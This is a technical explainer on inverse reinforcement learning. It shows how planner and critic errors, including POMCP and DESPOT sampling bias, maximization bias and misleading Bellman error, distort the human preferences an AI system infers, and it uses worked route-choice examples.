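# How errors in an AI's value estimates distort the human preferences it infers

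## How an AI infers preferences from its own value estimates

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behavior that earns a high score under a given reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, while IRL looks for a reward function that would explain observed behavior. Researchers want this mostly because people struggle to write down everything they care about; Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call doing so by hand "often infeasible". Economists have studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s as dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at much the same equations.

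The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes using recorded trips to infer how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Worldwide, the resulting routes exactly matched the driver's actual route in 49.6% of cases, compared with 42.8% for routes chosen using a hand-designed score.

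To explain a choice, an IRL system needs to know how good each option was. When the consequences extend into the future, the system has to calculate this itself, using its own planning algorithm or trained network. An error in this calculation can carry over into the inferred preferences as if it were a fact about the person.

### Basic terms

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the decision maker takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability p(s′ | s, a) that depends only on s and a. The reward r(s, a) scores the step. Researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as minutes spent and harm done. The reward weights, w, express how much each feature matters to the person, and the AI tries to infer them.

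A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a now and acting well afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

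The sum runs over possible next states and the maximum over the actions available in each. Since the equation defines every value in terms of other values, an error about a distant state can affect the estimated values of the current options. A planner estimates Q by simulating or computing futures from a model of the world. A critic is a trained network that outputs values without searching ahead.

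Often the decision maker cannot see the state directly, as when a driver at home cannot tell whether a bridge has iced over. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models such cases. The decision maker gets observations that give only partial information about the state, and keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over the possible states. Action values then depend on this belief, and Q(b, a) averages over the possibilities, weighted by probability.

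### A choice between two routes

Suppose a person drives to work by one of two routes (all the numbers are illustrative). The safe route takes 10 minutes. The short route takes 6 minutes but carries an expected harm of h = 2, which might come from a one-in-five belief that the road is icy and a harm of 10 if it is. Each minute costs one unit of reward and each unit of harm costs w units, so w is the number of minutes the person would give up to avoid one unit of harm. The action values are:

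Q(safe) = −10  
Q(short) = −6 − 2w

The value gap in favor of the safe route is therefore 2w − 4, so the routes tie at w = 2. The gap is positive for a more cautious person, who has a higher w, and negative for someone in a hurry.

### The inference loop

An IRL system that wants w from a record of trips goes through the following steps:

1. Propose reward weights.
2. Compute the action values under those weights.
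3. Turn the values into choice probabilities, using a model of how people choose.
4. Compare the probabilities with what the person did.
5. Update the weights, or the probability attached to them, and start again.

For turning values into probabilities, the usual choice is the Boltzmann model, which machine learning also knows as the softmax and economics as the multinomial logit:

P(a | s, w) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

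The sum runs over all available actions, and Q is the value under the proposed w. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best action. (Economists usually write the formula with a scale σ, which is 1/β.) For any two actions, the log odds of choosing one over the other are β times the difference in their Q values. As Rawat and Rust point out, this means we can infer only differences in Q from choices. Adding ten points to the value of both routes would leave the choice probabilities unchanged.

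Economists derive the softmax formula by assuming that people always choose the best option, but partly for reasons an outside observer can't see, such as an errand on the way. If the value these hidden reasons add to each option follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, instead derive it as the distribution that assumes the least about someone who settles for a nearly best option. Neither derivation shows that real people behave this way, but the model is tractable and often about right, and most of the field uses it.

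With β = 1, the model predicts that a person takes the safe route 12% of the time if w = 1, 50% if w = 2, 73% if w = 2.5 and 88% if w = 3. For a person who chose the safe route on 73 of 100 trips, the maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore w = 2.5, the weight that makes those choices most probable. Solving for w directly gives the same answer. The model's log-odds are 2w − 4 and the log-odds of 73% are about 1, so 2w − 4 = 1 and w = 2.5.

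Bayesian IRL infers a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best guess. Ramachandran and Amir introduced it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), arguing that a typical problem has too little information to determine a single answer. The update multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward by the likelihood of the observed choices under that reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. If w = 2, 2.5 and 3 start out equally probable in the route example, a single safe trip changes their probabilities to 23.7%, 34.6% and 41.7%. After the 100 trips, the probability of w = 2.5 is more than 99.9%. Maximum likelihood doesn't record this uncertainty, but it has been easier to run on large problems.

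### Whose values the loop uses

The loop never uses the driver's own estimate of the two routes. The trip record shows which road the driver took, but not how much harm the driver expected on the other one. The h = 2 in the formula is the machine's estimate, and if it is wrong, the w that reproduces the 73% will generally be wrong too.

With two routes and one unknown, a machine can easily compute the values correctly. Realistic problems are harder because the values change with every proposed reward. Ramachandran and Amir noted that evaluating a candidate reward R "requires calculation of the optimal Q-function for R, an expensive operation", and their algorithm reduces the work by starting each new solution from the previous one. Rawat and Rust estimate that an exact solution by policy iteration, a standard method, takes on the order of n³ arithmetic operations per round for n states, and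 n grows exponentially with the number of variables. Six variables with ten levels each make a million states, so one round for one candidate reward takes about 10^18 operations.

Systems therefore approximate these values. The Google Maps network has about 200 million states, and its developers built a planner with an adjustable horizon. For the first few steps of a trip, the planner spreads probability over many routes, which takes a lot of computation. Beyond the horizon, it switches to a faster search for the single best path. Kraske, Saksena and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search*, work with hidden states and get their value estimates from DESPOT, a planner that samples possible futures while the system is running.

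Some newer methods infer action values first and then compute the reward from them. Bajgar and colleagues infer a distribution over Q-values, then recover the reward using the Bellman equation, which gives r(s, a) as Q(s, a) minus the discounted expected value of the next state. This avoids solving the planning problem for each candidate reward, and it let them run Bayesian IRL on raw pixels from Atari games. The Q-values are still the machine's estimates, though. They come from a neural network, and the method also approximates the maximum over actions.

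### Three sources of error

An inferred preference can be wrong because of how the person chose, because of what the AI assumes about how people choose, or because the AI miscalculated the values.

People often fail to choose what they prefer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system that assumes people choose what they prefer would wrongly infer that this person wants to keep smoking. They also simulated a diner who went to a donut shop on two outings and a vegetarian café on one. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred that the diner preferred donuts. Their own model, which allows for people giving in to whatever is close by, assigned a probability of 0.59 to the diner preferring the café.

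As the diner example shows, a human bias does less damage when the machine's model includes it. The damage comes from a mismatch between how the person chooses and how the machine assumes they choose. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) write these as two policies, each with its own Q-function, and study how the inferred reward changes as the policies diverge. In the route example, a wrong β is enough to distort the inferred preference. A person with β = 2 and w = 2.25 also takes the safe route 73% of the time, but a machine that assumes β = 1 will infer w = 2.5.

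An AI with accurate value estimates can still infer the wrong preferences if it wrongly assumes that a person shares its beliefs about the world. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right side of a grid and wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, so the person prefers that the robot leave by the left edge. An AI with an accurate map that assumes the person also knows the layout will infer that something valuable lies on the left. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) raises a similar concern about drivers who overlook obstacles, since IRL typically assumes that people have a complete and accurate picture of the task.

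An AI can't learn how people choose from any amount of data unless it also assumes something about them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) repeats a short proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that for any reward function, some decision procedure ignores the reward and outputs exactly the observed behavior. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids part of the problem by collecting behavior on tasks where the reward is already known.

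Value error is the machine's estimated value minus the true value. It can occur even when the person behaves exactly as the model assumes. The error consists of noise, a random part that varies between planner runs or training runs, and bias, a systematic part that stays the same across them.

Shah and colleagues measured how much an imperfect planner can distort inferred rewards. They simulated people moving through small gridworlds in which seven squares carried rewards, inferred the rewards from the movements, and then checked how much true reward a planner would earn by following the inferred ones. With optimal demonstrators and an exact planner inside the inference, it earned 98.1% of the maximum. They then replaced the exact planner with a value iteration network, a neural network that learns to imitate planning. The figure fell to 87.3%, even when they trained the network on optimal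 behavior so that the assumption about the demonstrators was still correct. The change of planner therefore accounts for the drop of about 11 points. The network was small and dates from 2019, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current systems.

Exact planning did not make up for a wrong model of the person, however. When the simulated people chose with Boltzmann noise, inference with the same exact planner earned only 8.7%. Value error was the smaller problem in that comparison, and there is no general reason to expect it to be the larger one. But the two problems need different fixes, since a better model of the person will not correct a planner that misses a rare accident. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) draws a related distinction in its bound on the error in the recovered reward, which has one term for misestimating how the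 person behaves and another for misestimating the Q-function.

Both kinds of error differ from ambiguity, which remains even with perfect value estimates and a perfect model of the person. Rawat and Rust describe families of reward functions that produce identical behavior in one environment but different behavior in another. More accurate planning doesn't reduce this ambiguity, but restricting the reward to a few known features, as in the route example, can.

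### The kinds of evidence this applies to

The trips in the example are demonstrations, in which the person does the task. Jeon and colleagues argued that many other kinds of feedback fit the same Boltzmann formula, provided one specifies the options the person had and the behavior each option stands for. In a demonstration, the options are all the courses of action the person could have taken. In a correction, someone pushes a robot arm aside, and the options are the possible pushes, each of which stands for the robot's original path bent to follow that push. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this scheme for demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, with reward weights w and a rationality parameter β.

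A proposed alternative is a single action that a user would have preferred to the planner's. Given such an action, Kraske and colleagues look for reward weights that make it worth at least as much as the one the planner chose. They use a hard inequality where the Boltzmann model uses a probability, but the values on both sides are the planner's estimates.

When people pick the better of two short clips of behavior, Marklund and Van Roy doubt that they just add up the rewards within each clip, which would require no value estimates. Someone watching a few moves of chess cares about who is likely to win from the final position, and a captured queen matters only because it affects that. Marklund and Van Roy's model adds to the reward inside the clip an estimate of the reward still to come. This estimate is fitted to the person's choices, so it can reflect the person's expectations even where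 they are mistaken. Models that score clips by regret instead use the optimal action values at every step.

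## How online planners misestimate the value of actions

Nobody can compute the optimal action values of a large POMDP exactly. The usual estimates come from planners that search ahead from a single belief until their time runs out, so the estimates are based on an unfinished search.

### Planning from the current belief

The number of states is only part of the difficulty. Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) point out in *DESPOT* that the number of possible histories of actions and observations also grows exponentially with the number of steps. One of their test problems is Pocman, a version of Pac-Man in which the player has only limited clues about where the ghosts are. It has about 10^56 states, 4 actions and 1,024 possible observations. Each move therefore allows 4,096 pairs of action and observation, and three moves allow 4,096³ histories, or about 69 billion.

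An offline planner tries to work out in advance what to do at every belief that could arise. An online planner chooses an action for the current belief only, takes it, updates the belief with the new observation and starts again. This takes far less computation, but it can still be too slow for a robot that needs an answer within a second. An IRL system has to repeat the search at every recorded choice for every candidate reward, which gives its designers a reason to keep each search short.

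### POMCP

The best-known online planner is POMCP (Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning), from 2010. Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, designed it to need only a simulator of the problem, without explicit probabilities. It stores the belief as a set of particles, which are sample states, with likelier states appearing more often. It also builds a tree of histories. For each history h and action a, the tree holds a count N(ha) of the simulations that took a, and their average return V(ha). At the root, V(ha) is the estimate of Q(b, a). Each simulation goes as follows:

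1. Draw a state from the particles and treat it as the true one.
2. At each history already in the tree, take the action with the highest V(ha) + c × √(log N(h) / N(ha)).
3. Get the next state, an observation and a reward from the simulator, and follow the matching branch.
4. On leaving the tree, add one new node and play out the rest with a fixed rollout policy, which may just move at random.
5. Work the discounted return into the average of every action taken inside the tree.

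The second term in step 2 is an exploration bonus, scaled by the constant c, that is largest for actions with few simulations. When time runs out, POMCP takes the action with the highest V.

Each return reflects one random future, so V is noisy. If returns have standard deviation σ, the average of n independent returns has a standard error of σ/√n, so halving the noise takes four times as many simulations. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (Lee, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives this 1/√n rate for POMCP and its relatives. The noise matters more when the actions are close in value. When Silver and Veness tried POMCP on the game Battleship, the possible shots differed little in value but the returns varied a lot, and the search tree did only slightly better than plain rollouts.

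V is also biased, because it averages over everything the search tried after a, including poor follow-ups tried only to explore. Suppose the best follow-up is worth 0 and another is worth −20. If a tenth of the simulations took the worse one and the rest took the best, the average is −2, although someone who acts well afterwards would get 0. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes it as well known that averaging underestimates a node's value and taking the maximum overestimates it.

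A weak rollout policy can do much more damage. Ye and colleagues built a problem called Bridge Crossing, in which a person stands at one end of a dark bridge with positions 0 to 9. Each move has a reward of −1, except the last step off the far end, which has a reward of 0. Calling for rescue has a reward of −20 minus the position number, and the rollout policy always calls for rescue immediately. With γ = 0.95, walking across has a return of −7.40. But when POMCP first simulates a step forward from position 0, the rollout calls for rescue from position 1, and the return is −1 − 0.95 × 21 = −20.95. This looks worse than the −20 from calling immediately, and taking two steps before calling looks worse still. With one second per move, POMCP scored −20.00, while DESPOT and two other planners found the better plan of walking across.

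POMCP also has to cut off each simulation. Silver and Veness did so once discounting reduced a reward to less than 1% of its face value, about 90 steps ahead at γ = 0.95, so the cutoff omits at most about 1% of the largest possible discounted total. A short search is a more serious limit because it plans only the first few steps and leaves the rest to the rollout policy. *Think Fast and Far* (Liang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) states that existing planners tend to perform poorly on problems that need more than about 15 steps of lookahead.

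Online planners are especially likely to misestimate the value of actions that gather information, because the benefit comes late. Pokharel (2024), in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, placed an agent in one of two hallways that look the same but have the positions of a goal (100 points) and a trap (−100 points) swapped. A short detour reveals which hallway it is. In 100 runs, POMCP never took the detour and averaged 4.85 points, while the best plan earns 88. A version with a bonus for reducing uncertainty averaged 82.35. This was one artificial problem, and in a longer hallway the bonus raised the total reward but lowered the discounted reward. People often check the road report before driving, and a planner with this flaw would rate that check as a waste of time.

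Running more simulations does not correct a bad set of particles. A hazard with a probability of 2% is missing from a random set of 100 particles about 13% of the time, and every simulation then starts from a state without it. The set can also shrink over time, because after each real observation POMCP keeps only simulated states that produced the same observation. Silver and Veness replenished it with slightly altered copies of existing particles. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) warn in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* that approximate beliefs may overlook unsafe states even when a separate check screens the planner's actions. Lee and colleagues describe how planners that weight their particles can end up with most of the weight on a few of them in high-dimensional problems, which makes the value estimates noisier.

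### DESPOT

DESPOT, the planner behind Kraske and colleagues' estimates, does its sampling before it searches:

1. Draw K scenarios from the current belief. A scenario is a starting state plus a list of random numbers that settles every later chance event, so a given sequence of actions leads to exactly one future. Ye and colleagues mostly used K = 500.
2. Start a tree that will include every action, but only the observations that occur in the scenarios.
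3. Give each new node a lower bound by running a default policy through its scenarios. Give it an upper bound by a more optimistic calculation, such as one that assumes the hidden state is visible.
4. From the root, follow the action with the highest upper bound, then the observation whose bounds most exceed their target gap. Expand the node at the end and update the bounds back to the root.
5. Repeat until the bounds at the root are close enough or time runs out, and take the action with the highest lower bound.

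DESPOT's tree has on the order of |A|^D × K nodes at depth D, where |A| is the number of actions. The full tree has |A|^D × |Z|^D, where |Z| is the number of observations. In practice, DESPOT builds only a small part of its tree.

These bounds describe the sampled scenarios, which may not resemble the world. A search that picks the best plan for a few scenarios can pick one that does well in them only by luck. Ye and colleagues demonstrated this with an adventurer who can stay put or drive toward a treasure, with a 50% risk of wrecking the vehicle on each move. Staying is the better choice. When the sensor had 2 possible readings, 500 scenarios were enough for the planner to always stay. With 50 possible readings, only about 5 scenarios fell on each branch, and the planner chose to drive in about half of the searches.

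To counter this, DESPOT maximizes the estimated value minus λ times the number of decision points in the plan's tree. With this penalty, the adventurer's average score rose from −6.06 to the optimal 0. But the penalized number is no longer an estimate of Q. With λ = 0.1, the setting for Pocman, a plan with 100 decision points loses 10 points. An inference system that read the result as a value would treat those 10 points as a loss to the person.

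DESPOT also depends on its default policy. In Pocman, with the better of two upper bounds, it averaged 318 points when the default policy reacted to ghosts and −8 when the default policy always went north. These scores measure value errors only indirectly. DESPOT can still miss rare events. A one-in-a-thousand accident is absent from 61% of sets of 500 scenarios, and deeper in the tree, where each branch has fewer scenarios, much more common events are missed too.

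### What the guarantees cover

Silver and Veness proved that POMCP's values converge to the optimal ones if the belief is exact, with a bias that shrinks in proportion to log N / N. This result is asymptotic, so it doesn't bound the error after 400 simulations. Ye and colleagues also cite a worst case in which the time needed to converge grows as a tower of exponentials.

For DESPOT, Ye and colleagues proved a bound for a finite number of scenarios. With probability at least 1 − τ, every plan π in the tree satisfies

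V(π) ≥ (1 − α)/(1 + α) × V̂(π) − R_max / ((1 + α)(1 − γ)) × (ln(4/τ) + |π| ln(K D |A| |Z|)) / (αK)

where V̂(π) is the plan's average over the scenarios, |π| is its size, R_max is the largest reward (with all rewards shifted to be non-negative) and α is any number between 0 and 1. The important feature is that small plans need fewer scenarios. As an error bar it is loose. Take 5 actions, 30 observations, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95, D = 90 and a plan with ten decision points. At 95% confidence with 500 scenarios, the guaranteed minimum is negative whatever α is, which tells us nothing because the rewards can't be negative. DESPOT performed well in experiments with 500 scenarios anyway, so the bound is probably very pessimistic.

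*Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Barenboim and Indelman, 2023) derives bounds that hold with certainty and can be computed at any point in the search. In the simplest version, the error in a plan's value is at most R_max times the sum, over future steps, of the probability of the histories that the tree has left out. If the tree omits 10%, 20% and 30% of the probability at the next three steps and R_max is 10, the value is off by at most 6. The bound also applies to each action separately, which makes it unusually relevant to preference inference. It requires a discrete problem and explicit probabilities for the starting states, transitions and observations, whereas POMCP needs only a simulator.

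*Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) gives the first probabilistic finite-time guarantee for this kind of tree search in POMDPs. After n simulations, the probability of an error larger than z / n^(1−η) in either direction is at most a constant times z^(−ξ). The exponent η can be as low as 1/2, which recovers the 1/√n rate. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a fixed horizon and a minimum probability for every observation that can occur. It covers a modified POMCP whose exploration bonus grows as a power of the number of visits, so it doesn't apply to the standard version. The theorem bounds the error in the value of the current belief but doesn't give a separate bound for each action there.

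Grouping similar observations extends the result to continuous observations. For a three-step problem with rewards between 0 and 1, the error bound after 5,000 simulations was about 2.0 at 80 to 90% confidence. The total discounted reward in that problem can't exceed 2.85, so the bound excludes few possible errors.

Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, split the error in a planner's value estimates into parts caused by the learned model, the particles, the simulations and the values at the tree's leaves. Searching deeper reduces the leaf error but increases the simulation error, so for a fixed number of simulations, their error bound falls and then rises as depth increases. Their analysis requires the search to choose actions by a rule that ignores the results so far and gives every action some minimum chance of being chosen. This excludes POMCP's rule,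 which mostly picks actions that have done well so far.

### Too few simulations for the person's choice

A planner that only has to act can reasonably concentrate on promising actions, because it doesn't need precise values for the worse ones. Preference inference does need them, because it relies on differences in value between actions, and the person has often rejected the action the planner ranks highest. This disagreement is guaranteed when a user proposes an alternative to the planner's action. It also arises because the system tries many reward weights, and the person's action looks inferior under those that fit the person badly.

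Suppose a driver took a mountain road, but the planner favors the highway and runs 384 of its 400 simulations on it, leaving 16 for the mountain road. If returns on both roads have a standard deviation of 40, the standard error of the estimated value is 40/√384 ≈ 2 for the highway and 40/√16 = 10 for the mountain road. The standard error of the difference between the two estimates is √(2² + 10²) ≈ 10.2, and almost all of it comes from the road the driver took. With 200 simulations on each road, it would have been 4.

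Nothing about this split is extreme. POMCP's rule tends to equalize the two scores including their bonuses, so a lead of Δ for the highway leads to counts n₁ and n₂ that satisfy

Δ ≈ c × √(log N) × (1/√n₂ − 1/√n₁)

With c = 40 and N = 400, a split of 384 simulations to 16 corresponds to a lead of about 19.5 for the highway. With the same lead and 4,000 simulations, the mountain road would get only about 29. The highway's standard error would fall from 2 to 0.6, but the mountain road's would fall only from 10 to 7.4. The 1/√N rate applies to each action's own number of simulations, which for a neglected action grows roughly with the logarithm of the total.

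A standard error can also be misleading about how the errors are distributed. A standard deviation of 40 could come from a 1% chance of an accident that loses 400 points, for an expected loss of 4. Sixteen simulations include no accident 85% of the time, and the planner then overestimates the mountain road by 4 points. If they include one accident, it underestimates the road by 21 points.

These errors would cancel on average if each action got a fixed number of simulations, but here the number depends on the results. An accident in the fifth simulation lowers the road's average by 80. The exploration bonus for an action with five simulations is only about 44, even after 400 simulations in total, so the planner may never simulate the road again and correct the estimate. An overestimate from a lucky start gets corrected, because it leads the planner to simulate that action more. Nie, Tian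 and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this kind of sampling makes averages too low in expectation. In their smallest example, each of two options gives 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. After one draw from each, the third draw goes to whichever did better, with ties going to the first option. The expected average for each option is then 0.4375, although the true value is 0.5.

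In their simulations with an upper confidence rule, the best option's bias soon vanished, but inferior options could stay underestimated for a long time. The theorem assumes that each option's payoffs come from a fixed distribution. It doesn't strictly apply to a search tree, where returns change as the planner finds better follow-up actions, but the same mechanism operates there.

The rollout policy biases the estimates in the same direction. Suppose the mountain road can lead to four observations, with five actions available after each. Sixteen simulations leave about four per observation, too few to try every action even once, so the rollout policy makes nearly all the later decisions. Since no policy can do better than the optimal one, the expected return is at most Q and usually less. The highway gets about 96 simulations per observation, enough for the planner to start distinguishing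 good later actions from bad ones. Even if the two roads had equal true values, the highway would tend to get the higher estimate. Repeating the search and averaging the results would reduce the noise but not this bias.

A planner can also overestimate a neglected action's value. In some experiments, Silver and Veness gave POMCP hints about which actions were sensible, and started each of those actions as if ten simulations had already earned the highest return seen in trial runs. After 16 real simulations, the ten invented ones still make up 38% of the average, which can easily make the value too high. Overlooking a possible accident or a penalty beyond the horizon has the same effect. But with plain rollouts and no invented simulations, I expect the neglected action's value to be too low more often than too high.

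### How far this holds for DESPOT

DESPOT removes the imbalance in noise. It runs every action at the root through all K scenarios, so with K = 500 and a standard deviation of 40, each action's value estimate starts with a standard error of about 1.8. It also uses the same scenarios for every action. If the road is icy in 30% of them, that holds for both routes, so part of the sampling error cancels when we subtract one value from the other.

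The bias remains because DESPOT searches unevenly, repeatedly expanding the action with the highest upper bound. If an action's upper bound falls behind early, the action gets little or no further search, and its lower bound stays close to the value of taking that action and then following the default policy. Using more scenarios would make the estimate of the default policy's value more precise, but it wouldn't bring that value closer to Q. A tighter upper bound helps the planner act, but it also lets the search drop an action sooner, before improving its lower bound.

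Suppose the search ends with the highway's value between −12 and −11 and the mountain road's between −30 and −13. Ignoring the size penalty, the highway is better across the sampled scenarios, so a planner that only has to act can stop. But the gap between the two values could be anywhere from 1 to 19, and subtracting the lower bounds gives 18. In a Boltzmann model with β = 0.2 and only these two roads, the driver takes the mountain road 45% of the time if the gap is 1 and 2% of the time if it is 19.

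## How learned critics misestimate values

A trained critic scores an action in a single pass through a network, which is fast enough to evaluate every recorded choice under many candidate rewards. Its errors come from training rather than from an unfinished search, and repeating the calculation reproduces them.

### Bootstrapping

The simplest way to train a critic is to let each episode run to its end and fit the value of every step to the total reward that followed. These targets are right on average but noisy, since each one reflects a single run. Many critics use bootstrapping instead, which means fitting each estimate to the reward just received plus the critic's own estimate for the next step:

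target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

This is the Bellman equation with one observed next state in place of the average over all possible next states. A critic that evaluates a fixed policy replaces the maximum with the value of the action that policy would take. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) explain in *GRPO-λ* that bootstrapping reduces the variance of the targets but biases them if the critic is inaccurate. Engineers often use a parameter λ to blend bootstrapping after one step (λ = 0) with waiting for the actual outcome (λ = 1).

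Suppose a drive takes 30 more minutes from a junction, but the critic's estimate is 20. The road leading to the junction takes 5 minutes, so training pulls its value toward −25 instead of −35 (ignoring discounting). The road before that picks up the same 10-minute error. More training on these earlier roads won't correct their values until the estimate at the junction improves.

The targets also move during training. A network uses the same weights for every state, so correcting one estimate changes others, including some that serve as targets. Engineers usually slow this down by computing the targets with an older, frozen copy of the network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) cites an experiment on 57 Atari games with DQN, a standard method that uses a frozen copy. In most training runs, DQN's value estimates still spiked by more than 10% and then recovered.

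### Maximization bias

Taking the maximum in the target adds another bias. Suppose n actions are equally good, and the critic's estimate of each is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Although each estimate is right on average, the largest is too high on average because it tends to belong to an action with positive noise.

With two actions, the larger of the errors e₁ and e₂ is their average plus half the distance between them:

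max(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ + e₂)/2 + |e₁ − e₂|/2

The first term averages zero. The difference e₁ − e₂ has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times its standard deviation. The maximum is therefore too high by ½ × 0.80 × 1.41σ ≈ 0.56σ. For n actions, the bias is

σ × ∫ x × n φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution. This comes to 1.03σ for four actions and 1.54σ for ten.

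The critic therefore overvalues actions that keep many options open. Suppose a highway and a town road are equally good, but the highway leads to a junction with two onward routes and the town road to one with ten, all equally fast. If the noise is 2 minutes, the critic overestimates the highway by 1.1 minutes and the town road by 3.1. An IRL system using this critic would have to account for an indifferent driver repeatedly passing up a road that the critic rates 2 minutes better.

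Bootstrapping compounds the bias, because an overestimate at one state becomes part of the target for the state before it. If every state has four equally good actions with fresh noise of size σ, the bias B of an action value settles where B = γ × (B + 1.03σ), which is about 9.3σ when γ = 0.9.

The bias is largest when the actions are equally good. When one action is clearly best, noise rarely changes which estimate is highest, so the bias is small. Rawat calculates the bias for a small problem in which an operator either keeps or replaces an engine. At high mileage, the true gap in value between the two options is 0.231. With noise of 0.05 the bias is 0.00001, but with noise of 0.5 it is 0.18, or 79% of the gap.

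The standard correction, double Q-learning, trains two critics on different data. One picks the action and the other estimates its value. The second critic's noise doesn't affect the choice, so its estimate of the chosen action is right on average. But the first critic sometimes picks the wrong action, so the result tends to be lower than the best action's value. In the engine problem with noise of 0.5, the first critic picks the worse option 37% of the time, which makes the estimate too low by 0.37 × 0.231 ≈ 0.086, about half the size of the original upward bias. Rawat reports that a version for deep networks reduced overestimation by a factor of three to five on 49 Atari games and improved median performance by 20%.

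In practice, the two networks' errors are correlated, so some overestimation remains. Clipped double Q-learning, a stricter variant, uses the smaller of the two estimates. If both have independent noise with standard deviation σ, the smaller one is too low by 0.56σ on average. This is a reasonable precaution when controlling a robot, but in preference inference it penalizes the actions whose values the critic estimates least precisely. An action with noise of 5 is underestimated by 2.8 points on average, while a familiar one with noise of 1 is underestimated by 0.6.

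### Actions missing from the data

A network outputs a value for any state and action, even if its training data included nothing similar. If a critic learns while the system acts, the system tries actions that the critic overestimates, and the results correct the estimates. A critic trained on a fixed set of records gets no such correction, but its targets still use the maximum value over all actions, including those that nobody took.

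This problem is severe in records of human choices, because they leave out the options that people turned down. A competent person's records may cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of state and action. Rawat simulated 2,000 decisions by someone who invests optimally in a simple economic model, and they covered only 11 of the 4,795 possible combinations. Critics trained on these records recommended the optimal action in only 6–8% of states.

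### Why a low Bellman error proves little

Engineers can rarely measure value error directly, because that requires the true values. They can measure the Bellman error, which is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation when the critic's estimates stand in for the true values. For a critic that evaluates a fixed policy, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show how the two are related. Writing Δ for the value error,

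Bellman error(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ × E[Δ(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over what happens next. Errors of the same sign at successive states therefore cancel. With γ = 0.99, a critic that is 1 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. If its errors are instead +1 or −1 at random, the average size of the Bellman error is about 1. Both critics are equally far from the true values.

A critic with the same error in every value estimate would do no harm in preference inference, because the gaps between values would be unchanged. Harm arises when Bellman errors share a sign along one route but not along another. For example, two routes might each have 100 steps, with a Bellman error of size 0.1 at every step. Without discounting, the value error at the start of a route is the sum of the Bellman errors along it. If they are all positive, the critic overestimates that route by 10. If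 their signs are random, they mostly cancel and leave an error of about 1. The average size of the Bellman error is the same on both routes, so it doesn't reveal the large error in the value gap between them.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

Missing data makes the problem worse, because the Bellman equation has a unique solution only if it holds everywhere the policy might go. Rawat illustrates this with the engine problem, which has four combinations of mileage and action. The data contain no examples of replacing the engine at high mileage, and the critic overestimates the value of that action by 10. The other three values can then be 7.4 to 9.0 too high and still satisfy their Bellman equations exactly. Training would stop there because no measurable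 error remains. The estimated gap in favor of replacing the engine at high mileage is 1.23, more than five times the true gap of 0.23.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on five simulated robots. They measured the true values of a fully trained control policy for each robot by running it, then compared several ways of training a critic to predict those values. One method, Bellman residual minimization, adjusts both sides of the Bellman equation to bring them together. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, holds the target fixed and adjusts only the current estimate.

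With a million steps of data from the policy itself, the first method had the lowest Bellman error but usually the highest value error. On the humanoid robot, its mean squared Bellman error was 1.1, compared with 45.6 for fitted Q-evaluation, but its value error was 6% of the average true value, compared with 2% for fitted Q-evaluation. When the data came from a much noisier version of the policy, which took a random action half the time, the first method's Bellman error fell to 0.07 while its value error rose to 63%. Fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 484 and a value error of 10%.

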